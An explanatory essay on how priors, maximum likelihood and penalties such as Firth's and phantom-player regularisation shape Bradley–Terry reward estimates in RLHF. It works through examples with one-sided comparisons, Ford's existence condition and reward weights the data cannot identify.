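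Defenders of the principle have looked for a rule that gives the same prior on every scale. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed one based on *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to a small change in a parameter. For one comparison, the Fisher information is 1/(θ(1 − θ)) on the θ scale and θ(1 − θ) on the γ scale. *Jeffreys' prior* is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, so on the θ scale its density is proportional to

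1/√(θ(1 − θ)).

Multiplying this by θ(1 − θ) converts it to the γ scale and gives √(θ(1 − θ)), the same density that the rule yields when applied directly to γ, so the distribution doesn't depend on which scale one starts from. This distribution puts about 29% of its probability on preferences that are more than 95% certain one way, which is between the figures for the two flat priors. Under Whelan's formula for the prior, two labelers have a 75% chance of agreeing, close to the 73% for InstructGPT, though average agreement is a weak test of a prior's shape.

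Jeffreys' rule makes the prior independent of the scale, but the MAP estimate still depends on the scale. In the table, the mode under Jeffreys' prior is 0.70 on the γ scale and 0.83 on the θ scale. Druilhet and Marin attribute the problem to measuring the density relative to ordinary length, and propose measuring it relative to Jeffreys' density instead. The estimate is then the same on all scales: 0.70 for a prior flat in θ, and 0.75, the maximum-likelihood answer, for Jeffreys' prior. *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds* obtains a similar result for the variance of a normal distribution, where the ordinary MAP estimate changes with the parametrisation and an invariant version always agrees with maximum likelihood.

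This is a reasonable argument for calling maximum likelihood the flat-prior answer, if "flat" means giving equal probability to sets of parameters that the data can tell apart equally well. But the agreement is not specific to Jeffreys' prior. Using any density as both the prior and the unit of length divides the posterior by its own prior, which leaves the likelihood. Jeffreys' prior also depends on the planned experiment. With more than two options, it changes with the number of comparisons planned for each pair.

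The physicist E. T. Jaynes instead required the prior to stay the same under every change that turns a problem into an equivalent one, a method known as *transformation groups*. For one pair, one such change is swapping the names A and B, which turns γ into −γ. A person who knows nothing about either response should therefore have a prior on γ that is symmetric around zero. That rules out a prior flat in the odds, because the odds on A and the odds on B are reciprocals and a density can't be flat in both. But the prior flat in θ, the prior flat in γ, and Jeffreys' prior all have this symmetry.

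A stronger requirement does single out one prior. If shifting γ by any constant also left the problem equivalent, the prior would have to be flat in γ over the whole line. This requirement is hard to defend. The harmless shift in the previous section adds a constant to both rewards and leaves γ unchanged, whereas this one changes γ itself. Shifting γ from 0 to 5 raises the preference probability from 50% to more than 99%. Someone who regards such problems as equivalent must find a reward difference between 100 and 101 just as plausible as one between 0 and 1.

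Jaynes also championed *maximum entropy*, the principle of choosing the most spread-out distribution consistent with what one knows. Given a finite list of options and no other information, this means assigning each the same probability. On a continuous scale, "spread out" has no meaning until one chooses a *base measure*, which defines the size of each stretch of the scale. Whelan shows for a single pair that if the base measure is uniform in θ, the maximum-entropy prior is flat in θ and bell-shaped in γ. If the only constraint is that the probabilities sum to one, the prior always has the same shape as the base measure, so the user's choice of base measure determines the prior.

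Dividing the parameter space into steps does not remove the dependence of MAP estimates on the scale, because the steps themselves must be defined on some scale. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) calls this dependence a subtle issue that disappears once the steps are meaningful, and Evans and Jang likewise ask the analyst to fix the smallest difference that matters in practice. On a finite list of candidates, each has a definite probability, and relabelling them changes nothing. But the list depends on how the steps were chosen. With a prior flat in θ, the most probable step after the four comparisons is near θ = 0.75 if the steps are small and equal in θ, and near θ = 2/3 if they are small and equal in γ. Equal steps in θ suit someone who wants to predict labelers' choices, while equal steps in γ suit someone who cares about the size of the reward.

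Norton accepts that one shouldn't prefer one possibility over another without a reason, but denies that treating them equally requires giving them equal probabilities. In his account of complete ignorance, every possibility has the same degree of support, so "A or B" has no more support than A alone, and these degrees don't add up as probabilities do. Others would represent ignorance with a range of probabilities, from 0 to 1 in the extreme case. Defenders of indifference answer that any unequal assignment would represent knowledge that the person doesn't have. This argument works well when the alternatives are interchangeable, such as three doors with a prize behind one of them. Reward differences of 0.1 and 10 aren't interchangeable, since they lead to quite different predictions about what people will choose.

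### Uniform over what?

Even on a finite list, equal probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided. Keynes's example, which Norton retells, is a book of unknown colour. If we have no more reason to expect red than not-red, the principle of indifference gives red a probability of 1/2. The same argument gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, so the three probabilities add up to more than 1.

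For reward functions, the problem arises from the ambiguities that the previous section described. Suppose that two responses, A and B, each have a reward of either 0 or 1. There are four possible reward functions, but (0, 0) and (1, 1) make the same predictions about every comparison, so the four functions form only three classes: A is better, B is better, or they are equal. A uniform prior over functions gives equality a probability of 1/2, while a uniform prior over classes gives it 1/3.

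The difference persists after the labelers choose A three times in four:

| Hypothesis | Posterior, uniform over functions | Posterior, uniform over classes |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 43% | 58% |
| The responses are equal | 51% | 34% |
| B is better | 6% | 8% |

With the prior over functions, the most probable conclusion is that the responses are equal. But the most probable single function is the one that makes A better, because the 51% probability of equality is split between two duplicate functions. Maximum likelihood also picks this function. Counting duplicates separately shifts probability towards conclusions with more duplicates, but a method that looks for the best single function ignores that shift.

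The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same choice when he tried to build a logic of induction. If three objects each either have a property F or lack it, there are eight complete descriptions of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap gave equal weight to each possible number of objects with the property (none, one, two or three), then divided each weight equally among the descriptions that fit. The description in which all three objects are F then has a probability of 1/4, and observing that one object is F raises the probability that another is F from 1/2 to 2/3. If each of the eight descriptions instead had a probability of 1/8, the probability that the next object is F would stay at 1/2 no matter how many others had been observed.

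Likewise, a prior that is uniform over all tables of rewards treats each response's reward as independent of the others. Even if labelers compared thousands of responses, the probabilities for a response they hadn't seen wouldn't change. A reward model is meant to score such responses, so a person who wants it to generalise can't consistently hold this prior. The model has to treat some responses as similar to others, and it does so through its weights.

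A uniform prior over weights does not imply a uniform prior over reward differences. Suppose the reward difference in a tiny network is the product of two weights, γ = u·v, each uniform between −3 and 3. If γ were uniform over its range of −9 to 9, it would fall between −0.9 and 0.9 with a probability of 10%. With uniform weights the probability is 33%, because the product is small whenever either weight is small. The uniform prior over weights thus favours small reward differences, even without an added term that favours them. Maximum likelihood ranks all pairs of weights with u·v = ln 3 equally.

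A prior can also be defined over behaviour. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) uses one prior for the reward function and another for the demonstrator's policy given that reward function. A uniform prior on one doesn't imply a uniform prior on the other. In the example of the robot that can reach the kitchen directly or through a corridor, suppose the corridor route is known to be worth 2. If the reward for the direct route is uniform between 0 and 10, the direct route has an 80% chance of being better. A uniform prior over which route is optimal would make that chance 50%.

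Some of these choices are easier to defend than others. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), which infers rewards from people's spontaneous reactions, uses a uniform prior over all possible rankings of the events in a task. The researchers tried other priors, found that the inference was generally sensitive to the choice, and recommended the uniform one when nothing justifies a bias. A person who knows nothing that distinguishes three events should give all six strict orders the same probability, because renaming the events turns any order into any other. But this prior does not specify how much better the best event is than the second best, which affects how much risk a policy should take to reach the best one.

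In one case from physics, evidence rather than reasoning about ignorance settled which arrangements to count as equally likely. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. If we treat them as distinguishable, there are four equally likely arrangements, and the particles share a state half the time. If we treat them as indistinguishable, there are only three, and they share a state two-thirds of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, photons follow the second count, no known particles follow the first, and nobody could have determined this in advance.

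### The case for using no prior

A frequentist statistician would object to this question. Frequentists don't assign probabilities to reward functions, since the true one is fixed even if nobody knows it. They treat maximum likelihood as a procedure and ask how it would perform over many repetitions of the data collection. A related school, which Evans and Jang associate with the statistician Richard Royall, bases its conclusions on the likelihood function alone, without priors or repeated sampling. On both views, maximum likelihood has no prior behind it, just as a sample average has none.

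Maximum likelihood is invariant under reparametrisation, meaning that the best γ always corresponds to the best θ. Changing the scale introduces no extra factor because the likelihood is a probability of the data, not a density over the parameters. Maximum likelihood is also *consistent* under standard conditions, which means that the estimate approaches the true value as the data grow. For one pair, the share of comparisons that A wins approaches θ by the law of large numbers, so the log-odds of that share approach γ.

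Enough comparisons of a single pair also make the choice of prior unimportant in this case. Suppose A wins 750 of 1,000 comparisons. The maximum-likelihood estimate of γ is 1.099, and the MAP estimate on the γ scale with a prior flat in θ is 1.096. Random variation in the labelers' choices would typically move either estimate by about 0.07, more than twenty times the gap between them.

The standard conditions are hard to meet, though. Labelers have to follow the assumed model, and the number of parameters usually has to stay fixed as the data grow. By the earlier figures, InstructGPT's reward model had at least 5,000 weights for each comparison in its training data. At that ratio, a theorem about the limit of infinite data offers little assurance.

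Consistency also requires that the data identify the reward function. Comparisons alone can't do this, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the likelihood. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the maximum-likelihood reward function becomes unique once the reward of a reference action is known. But knowing that reward isn't enough when the comparisons don't connect all the responses. Suppose labelers compare A with B and C with D, but never a response from one pair with a response from the other. Setting the reward of A to zero makes it possible to estimate the reward of B, but adding any constant to the rewards of both C and D still leaves the likelihood unchanged. A million comparisons would give excellent estimates of r(A) − r(B) and r(C) − r(D), but they wouldn't show whether C is better than A, which is needed to train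 a policy that can choose among all four responses.

Invariance doesn't break the tie either, because the same set of reward functions ties for first place on every scale. This is the case where it is most accurate to say that maximum likelihood treats reward functions equally, since the tied functions have equal likelihoods. A prior that is flat across the tied functions stays flat however many of these comparisons are collected, and a prior that isn't flat across them also keeps its shape. Someone who initially expects C to be about as good as A, and who sees no connection between that question and the two differences the labelers measured, will expect the same after a million comparisons. A trained reward model still gives a definite number for r(C) − r(A), and neither the likelihood nor a flat prior accounts for it.

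## What happens when one option wins every comparison?

In the last section's example, A won three comparisons out of four. If A wins all four instead, the likelihood has no highest point. With γ for the reward gap r(A) − r(B), as before,

L = σ(γ)⁴,

which is 0.06 at γ = 0, 0.60 at γ = 2 and 0.97 at γ = 5. The slope of log L is 4σ(−γ). This is positive for every γ, so widening the gap always raises the likelihood, which approaches 1 but never gets there. Statisticians say that the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite, or that it doesn't exist.

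Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, considers a player who beats another five times in a row. He calls the infinite estimate "a mathematically faithful summary of the likelihood" but rarely a satisfactory prediction, since five games don't justify a probability of 1 for the sixth. In RLHF an infinite gap would also defeat the KL penalty. The trained policy's odds of A over B are the reference policy's odds times exp(γ/λ), which is infinite however large λ is. (Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.)

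One-sided results are common when there are few comparisons or the two responses are far apart in reward. If the true reward gap is 1, one of the responses wins all four comparisons 29% of the time. If the gap is 3, one response wins every comparison 82% of the time with four comparisons and 38% of the time with twenty.

A flat prior doesn't help. If it is bounded, the MAP estimate is its upper limit, which is 10 for a prior flat in γ from −10 to 10 and 100 if the limits are ±100. If the prior is flat over the whole line, the posterior density would have to be proportional to σ(γ)⁴, whose integral is infinite, so there is no posterior distribution.

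### Ford's condition

With many options, an option can lose some of its comparisons and still end up infinitely far above another. In 1957 the mathematician L. R. Ford Jr. found the exact condition for finite estimates. As Butler and Whelan (2000) state it in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, the estimates are finite if and only if there is no way to divide the options into two groups so that one group won every comparison between them. The condition also fails if labelers never compared the two groups, because then neither group lost a comparison to the other.

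*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) puts the condition in terms of a graph. Draw an arrow from one option to another if the first has beaten the second at least once. Ford's condition holds when the graph is *strongly connected*, meaning that one can travel from any option to any other by following the arrows. Take five options' worth of trouble down to four, with one comparison for each arrow:

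A → B → C → A, and C → D.

D lost its only comparison, so no arrow leads out of it. Maximum likelihood gives A, B and C equal rewards and places D infinitely far below them. If D then beats A in a fifth comparison, the arrows D → A → B → C → D form a cycle through all four options, and the estimates become finite: about 0.53 for C, 0 for B and D, and −0.53 for A.

Butler and Whelan use the arrows to sort pairs of options. If there is a path in both directions, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If there is a path in only one direction, the option at its start wins with a fitted probability of 1. If there is no path, the probability is arbitrary. For example, suppose C beats both D and a new option, E, and there are no other comparisons involving D or E. Both are infinitely far below C, but the likelihood doesn't determine which of them is better. Butler and Whelan recommend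 identifying the infinite gaps first and then fitting the remaining comparisons.

Software can report finite estimates when the maximum likelihood estimates are infinite. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the first 262 games of the 2014–15 NBA season, in which the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. A standard routine gave no warning and reported that the 76ers' strength was 19.24 below that of the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97. The correct values were minus infinity for the difference and infinity for its standard error. Anyone who trusted the output would conclude that there was no evidence of a difference between the 76ers and the Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games.

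*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that Ford's condition also can't be checked before the results are in. Statisticians have therefore looked for conditions on the true rewards and the plan of comparisons that make a finite answer very likely. An early result covered plans that compare every pair, provided there are enough comparisons and the rewards aren't too spread out. The 2021 paper extends this to any plan.

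### When each response appears only once

There is plenty of data for rating whole language models, but far less for training reward models. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite an online arena in which people had compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million matches. A typical reward modeling dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, since each response appears once. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

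If every response has its own free reward, such a dataset fails Ford's condition completely. Its win graph consists of separate arrows from winners to losers, with no path from any loser back to the winner. Rankings like those used for InstructGPT don't solve the problem, because the top response in a ranking beats all the others and the bottom one loses to all of them. The reward estimates can be finite only if the responses share features or the objective includes a penalty.

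In the feature-based approach that Sun and colleagues describe, the reward depends on an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises the prompt and response. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Suppose the only feature is length, so that a response's reward is w times its length, and the longer response wins seven comparisons out of ten. Raising w indefinitely would make the three exceptions less and less probable, so the best w is finite even though no response appears twice.

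Features stop helping once some set of weights scores every winner above its loser, because each doubling of those weights raises the likelihood. Such weights always exist when there are at least as many features as comparisons and the differences in features between winners and losers are linearly independent. A neural network that orders every training pair correctly has the same problem, because scaling up its last layer raises the likelihood. InstructGPT's reward model had thousands of weights per comparison, which gave it ample capacity to order every training pair correctly.

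Sun and colleagues prove that a network's predicted preferences approach the true ones as the data grow, provided that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding and training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss. They have to cap their measure of error, because the usual measure becomes infinite if the network gives zero probability to a choice that people sometimes make. The bound also improves very slowly when the embedding is large. Apart from logarithmic factors, it shrinks like

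n^(−s/(s + d)),

where n is the number of comparisons, s depends on how regular the problem is, and d is the number of dimensions. With s = 4 and d = 1,000, a thousandfold increase in n reduces this factor by less than 3%.

Maximum likelihood can estimate an infinite reward gap between two options even when the dataset is large. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare option 1 with option 2 a thousand times and with option 3 only once. Option 3 has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it does, its estimated lead over option 1 is infinite. A policy that maximises the estimated reward will then always choose option 3, whose true reward is 0.

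Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a three-option problem in which the maximum-likelihood estimate has at least a 9% chance of an arbitrarily large expected loss on new comparisons. This is compatible with the consistency of maximum likelihood, because in their construction the share of comparisons that involve option 3 shrinks as the dataset grows. To fix the problem, they move the labels towards the model's own predictions after each pass through the data. The model then learns the observed frequencies for pairs that labelers compared often and largely ignores the rest.

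### Four requirements for a prior

A prior can also keep the estimates finite. Whelan set four requirements for priors used to rate sports teams fairly. Swapping two teams should not change the prior, and neither should swapping wins and losses, which flips the sign of every reward. The prior should have a finite total, so that it is a probability distribution. Removing a team should not change the prior for the remaining teams, so the prior for A and B should be the same whether or not C is on the list.

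The table gives Whelan's verdicts, with each family of priors in its most symmetric form.

| Prior | Symmetry between options | Symmetry between winning and losing | Finite total | No effect from removing an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in the rewards | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum entropy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jeffreys | Yes, if the plan compares every pair equally often | Yes | Yes | No |
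| Dirichlet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conjugate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gaussian | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised logistic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The flat prior fails only because its integral is infinite. Whelan notes that the resulting posterior has a finite integral under the same conditions Ford gave for the likelihood to have a finite maximum, so a flat prior gives a valid posterior exactly when maximum likelihood gives a finite estimate.

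A *Dirichlet* prior treats the exponentials of the rewards as shares that add up to 1. It doesn't treat winning and losing alike, because it makes an option more likely to be much worse than the others than much better. With three options and all divisions of the shares equally likely, the density over rewards is about three times as high where one option's reward is 3 below the other two as where it is 3 above them.

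A *conjugate* prior has the same mathematical form as the likelihood, so it acts like extra data. The symmetric version adds the same number of imaginary wins and losses between every two options. The maximum-entropy prior is the special case of one win and one loss per pair, if the base measure is uniform in the choice probabilities. These imaginary results break the last requirement. If A beats B in all four of their comparisons and there are no other options, the extra win and loss bring the score to 5–1, and the estimated gap is ln 5, about 1.61. If we add an option C that nobody has compared with anything, the estimated gap between A and B falls to 1.28, because A and B now each have one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against C. With eight such options, it falls to 0.58.

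Jeffreys' prior has the same defect. If labelers will compare A and B twice and there are no other options, it gives a 25% chance that each wins once. Adding a third option lowers that chance to about 22%, even if labelers never compare that option with anything.

The Gaussian and generalised logistic priors avoid this by giving each reward an independent distribution. Independence guarantees that removing an option has no effect, and using the same symmetric distribution for every option ensures the two symmetries.

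### Fictitious wins and losses

The generalised logistic prior gives a reward r a density proportional to

[σ(r)·σ(−r)]^η.

In the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r) is the probability that an option with reward r beats one with reward 0, and σ(−r) is the probability that it loses. Multiplying the likelihood by this prior therefore has the same effect as adding η wins and η losses for each option against a reference option with reward 0. η need not be a whole number, and Whelan mentions a rating system for American college hockey that used half a win and half a loss.

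Glickman calls the reference option a *phantom player*. Every real option has both beaten it and lost to it, so there is a path from any option to any other through the phantom, and Ford's condition always holds. The phantom also fixes the arbitrary constant, because adding 5 to every real reward would make the imaginary losses so improbable that the more probable imaginary wins could not compensate.

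For the case of four wins in four, let a and b be the rewards of A and B, and give each response one fictitious win and one fictitious loss. The quantity to maximise is

4 log σ(a − b) + log σ(a) + log σ(−a) + log σ(b) + log σ(−b).

The two responses are mirror images, so b = −a at the maximum, and the slope is zero when

4σ(−2a) = 2σ(a) − 1.

The solution is a ≈ 1.01, which makes the gap about 2.02 and gives A an 88% chance of winning the next comparison. With independent Gaussian priors of mean 0 and variance 1, the last four terms are replaced by −a²/2 − b²/2 and the condition becomes 4σ(−2a) = a. The gap is then about 1.48, which gives A an 81% chance of winning. Both answers are MAP estimates on the reward scale and would be different under another parametrisation.

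The next table shows how the estimated gap grows with the length of an unbroken run of wins. It includes Firth's penalty, which the next part explains.

| Method | A wins 1 of 1 | A wins 4 of 4 | A wins 100 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Firth's penalty | 1.10 | 2.20 | 5.30 |
| One fictitious win and loss each against a reference | 1.06 | 2.02 | 4.78 |
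| One fictitious win and loss between A and B | 0.69 | 1.61 | 4.62 |
| Gaussian priors with variance 1 | 0.67 | 1.48 | 3.91 |

The Gaussian prior shrinks large gaps more because its penalty grows with the square of the reward. Glickman shows that the phantom player's penalty is also close to quadratic for small rewards, where it matches a Gaussian prior with variance 2/η, but grows only linearly for large ones. A Gaussian prior with variance 2 gives a gap of 1.97 after four wins, close to the phantom player's 2.02.

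Fictitious results between A and B themselves are easier to calibrate. Glickman suggests asking how likely A should be to win again after winning a single comparison. With δ fictitious wins and losses each, the answer is

(1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ),

so δ = 1 gives 2/3, while someone who wants 99% should set δ to 1/98. An earlier proposal by Conner and Grant, which *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) recounts, adds a small constant to every option's win count against every other. Conner and Grant proved that where Ford's condition already holds, the ranking stays the same.

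A prior can make the estimates finite without correcting a misleading comparison. In Zhu and colleagues' example, suppose that option 3 wins its only comparison with option 1. With Gaussian priors of variance 1, option 3's estimated reward is still higher, but by about 0.18 instead of infinity. A KL penalty can then keep the policy from strongly favoring either option until further comparisons show which is better.

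Penalties that only fix the arbitrary constant don't keep the estimates finite. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) contrasts a penalty on the square of the sum of all rewards with one on the square of each reward. The penalty on the sum is zero for any rewards that add up to zero, so it creates no bias however strong it is, but it also can't prevent an infinite gap. The penalty on each reward keeps the estimates finite by biasing them towards zero.

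### Firth's penalty

The statistician David Firth started from a different complaint about maximum likelihood, which is that it tends to overestimate reward gaps in small samples. In 1993 he proposed a penalty that removes the largest part of this bias. For the Bradley–Terry model, the quantity to maximise is

log L + ½ log det(XᵀWX).

The matrix X has one row for each comparison, with 1 in the column for one option, −1 in the column for the other, and zeros elsewhere. It leaves out the column of one option, whose reward is fixed at zero. W is a diagonal matrix with θ(1 − θ) for each comparison, where θ is the predicted probability. The determinant is that of the Fisher information matrix, so the added term is the logarithm of Jeffreys' prior.

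If labelers compare a single pair n times, the determinant is nθ(1 − θ), and the penalty is equivalent to adding half a win and half a loss. If A wins all four comparisons, its adjusted record is 4.5 wins in 5, which gives it a 90% chance of winning and a gap of ln 9, about 2.20. As the gap grows towards infinity, θ(1 − θ) falls to zero and its logarithm falls to minus infinity. The likelihood never exceeds 1, so the penalized log-likelihood also falls to minus infinity. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the estimates are always finite if X has full rank, and that the penalty pulls the predictions towards 50%. For the 76ers, the penalty gives a finite strength with a finite standard error.

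Full rank requires the comparisons to link all the options. If N responses appear in N/2 separate pairs, the pairs aren't linked to each other, so the determinant is zero whatever the rewards are, and its logarithm is undefined. Firth's penalty can handle one-sided results, but it needs shared features when comparisons don't link the responses, whereas adding a phantom player links them directly. *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models* (2022) offers a simpler penalty that keeps Firth's main advantages and needs only a small change to the data.

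Predicting well can require more shrinkage than removing bias does. Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, compared maximum likelihood, Firth's penalty and a Gaussian prior on 28 seasons of English Premier League football. They estimated each team's strength from the first 10 to 30 weeks of a 38-week season and predicted the remaining matches. After 10 or 15 weeks, maximum likelihood often did worse than a forecast based only on the long-run shares of home wins, draws and away wins. Firth's penalty beat maximum likelihood in every season, and the Gaussian prior usually did better still. In simulations with few items and few comparisons, good predictions needed considerably more shrinkage than Firth's penalty provides.

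### How strong should the prior be?

Varin and Firth estimate the variance of their Gaussian prior from pairs of comparisons that share an item. They count how often the shared item wins both comparisons or loses both. This happens half the time if all items are equally strong, and two-thirds of the time if the items differ so much that the stronger one always wins. Where the observed share falls between these limits gives an estimate of the variance. In simulations, the predictions were almost indistinguishable from those of cross-validation, which tries several variances and keeps the one that best predicts held-out comparisons. The method also worked well when a few items were much stronger or weaker than a normal distribution would suggest.

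Models of baseball team strength need a very strong prior. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry for Applications in Major League Baseball*, Phelan and Whelan (2017) estimated the spread of team strengths in each season from 2010 to 2016 and found standard deviations between 0.24 and 0.32. They used each season's spread to set the prior for the next. Glickman reached a similar answer by cross-validation on the 2,430 games of the 2025 season. The best prior gave every team 40 wins and 40 losses against a phantom player, which is roughly equivalent to a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 0.22. It reduced the estimated chance that the Milwaukee Brewers, the strongest team, would beat the Colorado Rockies, the weakest, from 80% to 71%. The prior was useful even though the maximum-likelihood estimates were already finite, because the dataset met Ford's condition.

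Neither method works when each response has its own free reward and appears in only one comparison. No two comparisons share a response, so there is nothing to count. Cross-validation fails because the model has no data on the responses in a held-out comparison and predicts 50% whatever the variance. Repeated judgements of the same pair can help. Under a phantom player with one win and one loss, two labelers agree about 73% of the time on average, the same rate as InstructGPT's contractors. Under Gaussian priors with variance 1, they agree about 64% of the time. If those contractors are typical, the larger estimate of 2.02 after four wins in four is more reasonable.

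### From sports teams to responses

Whelan excludes any knowledge that distinguishes one team from another because building it into a rating would be unfair. For example, a league can't give a team a lower starting rating for doing badly ten years ago. Responses don't have to be treated fairly in this way. If a response to a medical question makes up a drug, a person can reasonably predict, before any labeler sees it, that it will lose, and the prior should reflect that. A symmetric prior is still appropriate when we know nothing that distinguishes the options.

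The Gaussian family can accommodate such knowledge. Whelan's requirements give every option the same mean and variance and every pair of options the same correlation, which is equivalent to independent rewards with a smaller variance. Without the symmetry requirement, a response can have a lower mean, and similar responses can have higher correlations. Suppose A beats B in all four of their comparisons, and C is a close paraphrase of A that nobody has compared with anything. If every reward has a variance of 1, A and C have a correlation of 0.9, and there are no other correlations, the estimates are 0.74 for A, −0.74 for B and 0.67 for C. With independent priors, the estimate for C would stay at 0.

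A prior also doesn't have to treat winning and losing symmetrically. Someone may believe that most responses to a prompt are about equally good and a few are disastrous. A prior with a long tail of low rewards would describe that belief reasonably well, even though it fails Whelan's test.

The other two requirements matter at least as much for rewards as for sports. A prior needs a finite total to give a posterior when the results are one-sided, as they are in most datasets for reward models. Unlike a league with a fixed number of teams, a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses to any prompt. Under the maximum-entropy prior, the estimated gap between two responses depends on how many others are on the list, so the researcher could change the estimate by listing more.

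## What decides between reward functions that the data cannot separate?

A prior has its largest effect when two reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, because the likelihood then does not favor either one. This can happen even with plenty of data and finite estimates.

Suppose a reward model uses only two features of an answer, accuracy and length, and computes

r = a·accuracy + b·length,

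with length in units of 100 words. In every pair that labelers see, one answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, and labelers choose it 88% of the time. The reward gap is then a + b in every pair, and the likelihood is highest when a + b = ln(0.88/0.12), which is about 2. The comparisons put no limit on a or b separately.

We set the reward of a typical answer to zero. Now suppose the policy finds an answer that is one unit less accurate and three units longer, so its reward is −a + 3b. With a KL penalty of strength λ = 1, RLHF multiplies the policy's odds of giving this answer instead of the typical one by the factor in the last column of the table.

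| Weights (a, b) | Reward gap in the training pairs | Score of the new answer | Change in the policy's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | −2 | × 0.14 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | × 7.4 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 6 | × 403 |

A squared penalty, which adds a small multiple of a² + b² to the loss, can break the tie. It is equivalent to a Gaussian prior. Among weights that add up to 2, a² + b² is smallest at (1, 1), where it is 2, compared with 4 at (2, 0) and (0, 2). An absolute-value penalty, |a| + |b|, corresponds to a prior with a sharp peak at zero. It equals 2 at all three points and everywhere between them, so it rules out only combinations with a negative weight, such as (3, −1), where it is 4, and leaves the rest tied.

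Both results depend on the unit of length. If we measure length in units of 50 words, the preferred answer is two units longer, and the best fit requires a + 2b′ = 2, where b′ is the weight per 50 words. The squared penalty a² + b′² is smallest at a = 0.4 and b′ = 0.8. The absolute-value penalty is smallest at a = 0 and b′ = 1, because a unit of b′ adds twice as much to the reward gap as a unit of a. The next table gives all the weights per 100 words.

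| Unit of length | Squared penalty picks | Score of the new answer | Absolute-value penalty picks | Score of the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | (0.4, 1.6) | 4.4 | (0, 2) | 6 |
| 100 words | (1, 1) | 2 | Anything from (2, 0) to (0, 2) | −2 to 6 |
| 200 words | (1.6, 0.4) | −0.4 | (2, 0) | −2 |

With either penalty, changing the unit of length from 50 to 200 words makes the new answer worse than the typical one instead of better. Researchers often remove this dependence on the unit by dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the dataset, but the weights then depend on which answers are in the dataset.

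### Why more comparisons don't help

As in the earlier example of two pairs of responses that no comparison connects, the prior keeps its shape across weights that fit equally well. If w and w′ give the observed choices the same probability, then by Bayes' rule

p(w | D) / p(w′ | D) = [P(D | w)·p(w)] / [P(D | w′)·p(w′)] = p(w) / p(w′).

The likelihoods cancel, and they always will if w and w′ make the same predictions about every possible comparison.

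Economic models often have parameters that no amount of data can determine, so econometricians have studied this situation closely. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, showed that a Bayesian analysis of such a model is always possible if the prior integrates to a finite total, but that for some quantities the posterior distribution is identical to the prior.

To find such a quantity in the example, write s for the sum a + b and d for the difference b − a. The likelihood depends only on s, so

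p(s, d | D) = p(s | D)·p(d | s).

As comparisons accumulate, the first factor narrows to a spike at s = 2, while the second never changes. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) derives a large-sample approximation to the posterior for models of this kind, in which the data determine some parameters and the rest can vary. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) extends the analysis to a broader class of methods. It likewise describes the data as determining a region, while the prior alone determines the distribution within it.

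Suppose someone's prior treats a and b as independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum s and the difference d are then independent, so the data do not change the distribution of d. The new answer's score is s + 2d. Before any comparisons, this score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.16. After unlimited comparisons, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is still 2.83. The person should therefore still see a 24% chance that the new answer is worse than the typical one.

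The data can still change beliefs about the length weight. With the same prior, the expected value of b rises from 0 to 1 and its variance falls by half, because a large sum suggests that both weights are large. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows more generally how data can inform a parameter that they don't identify, when the prior links it to parameters that they do. How much the person learns about b depends on how the prior divides a given sum between the two weights. Someone who expects length to matter less might give b a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. After the same data, they expect b to be 0.4 and think there is a 59% chance that the new answer is worse.

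With a flat prior, how the sum is divided between the two weights depends on the prior's range. If the prior is flat over the whole plane, there is again no posterior distribution, a problem with improper priors that Poirier warns about. If it is flat between −10 and 10 for each weight, unlimited data leave b uniform between −8 and 10, and the new answer has a 47% chance of being worse. If it is flat between 0 and 10, b is uniform between 0 and 2, and the chance is 25%.

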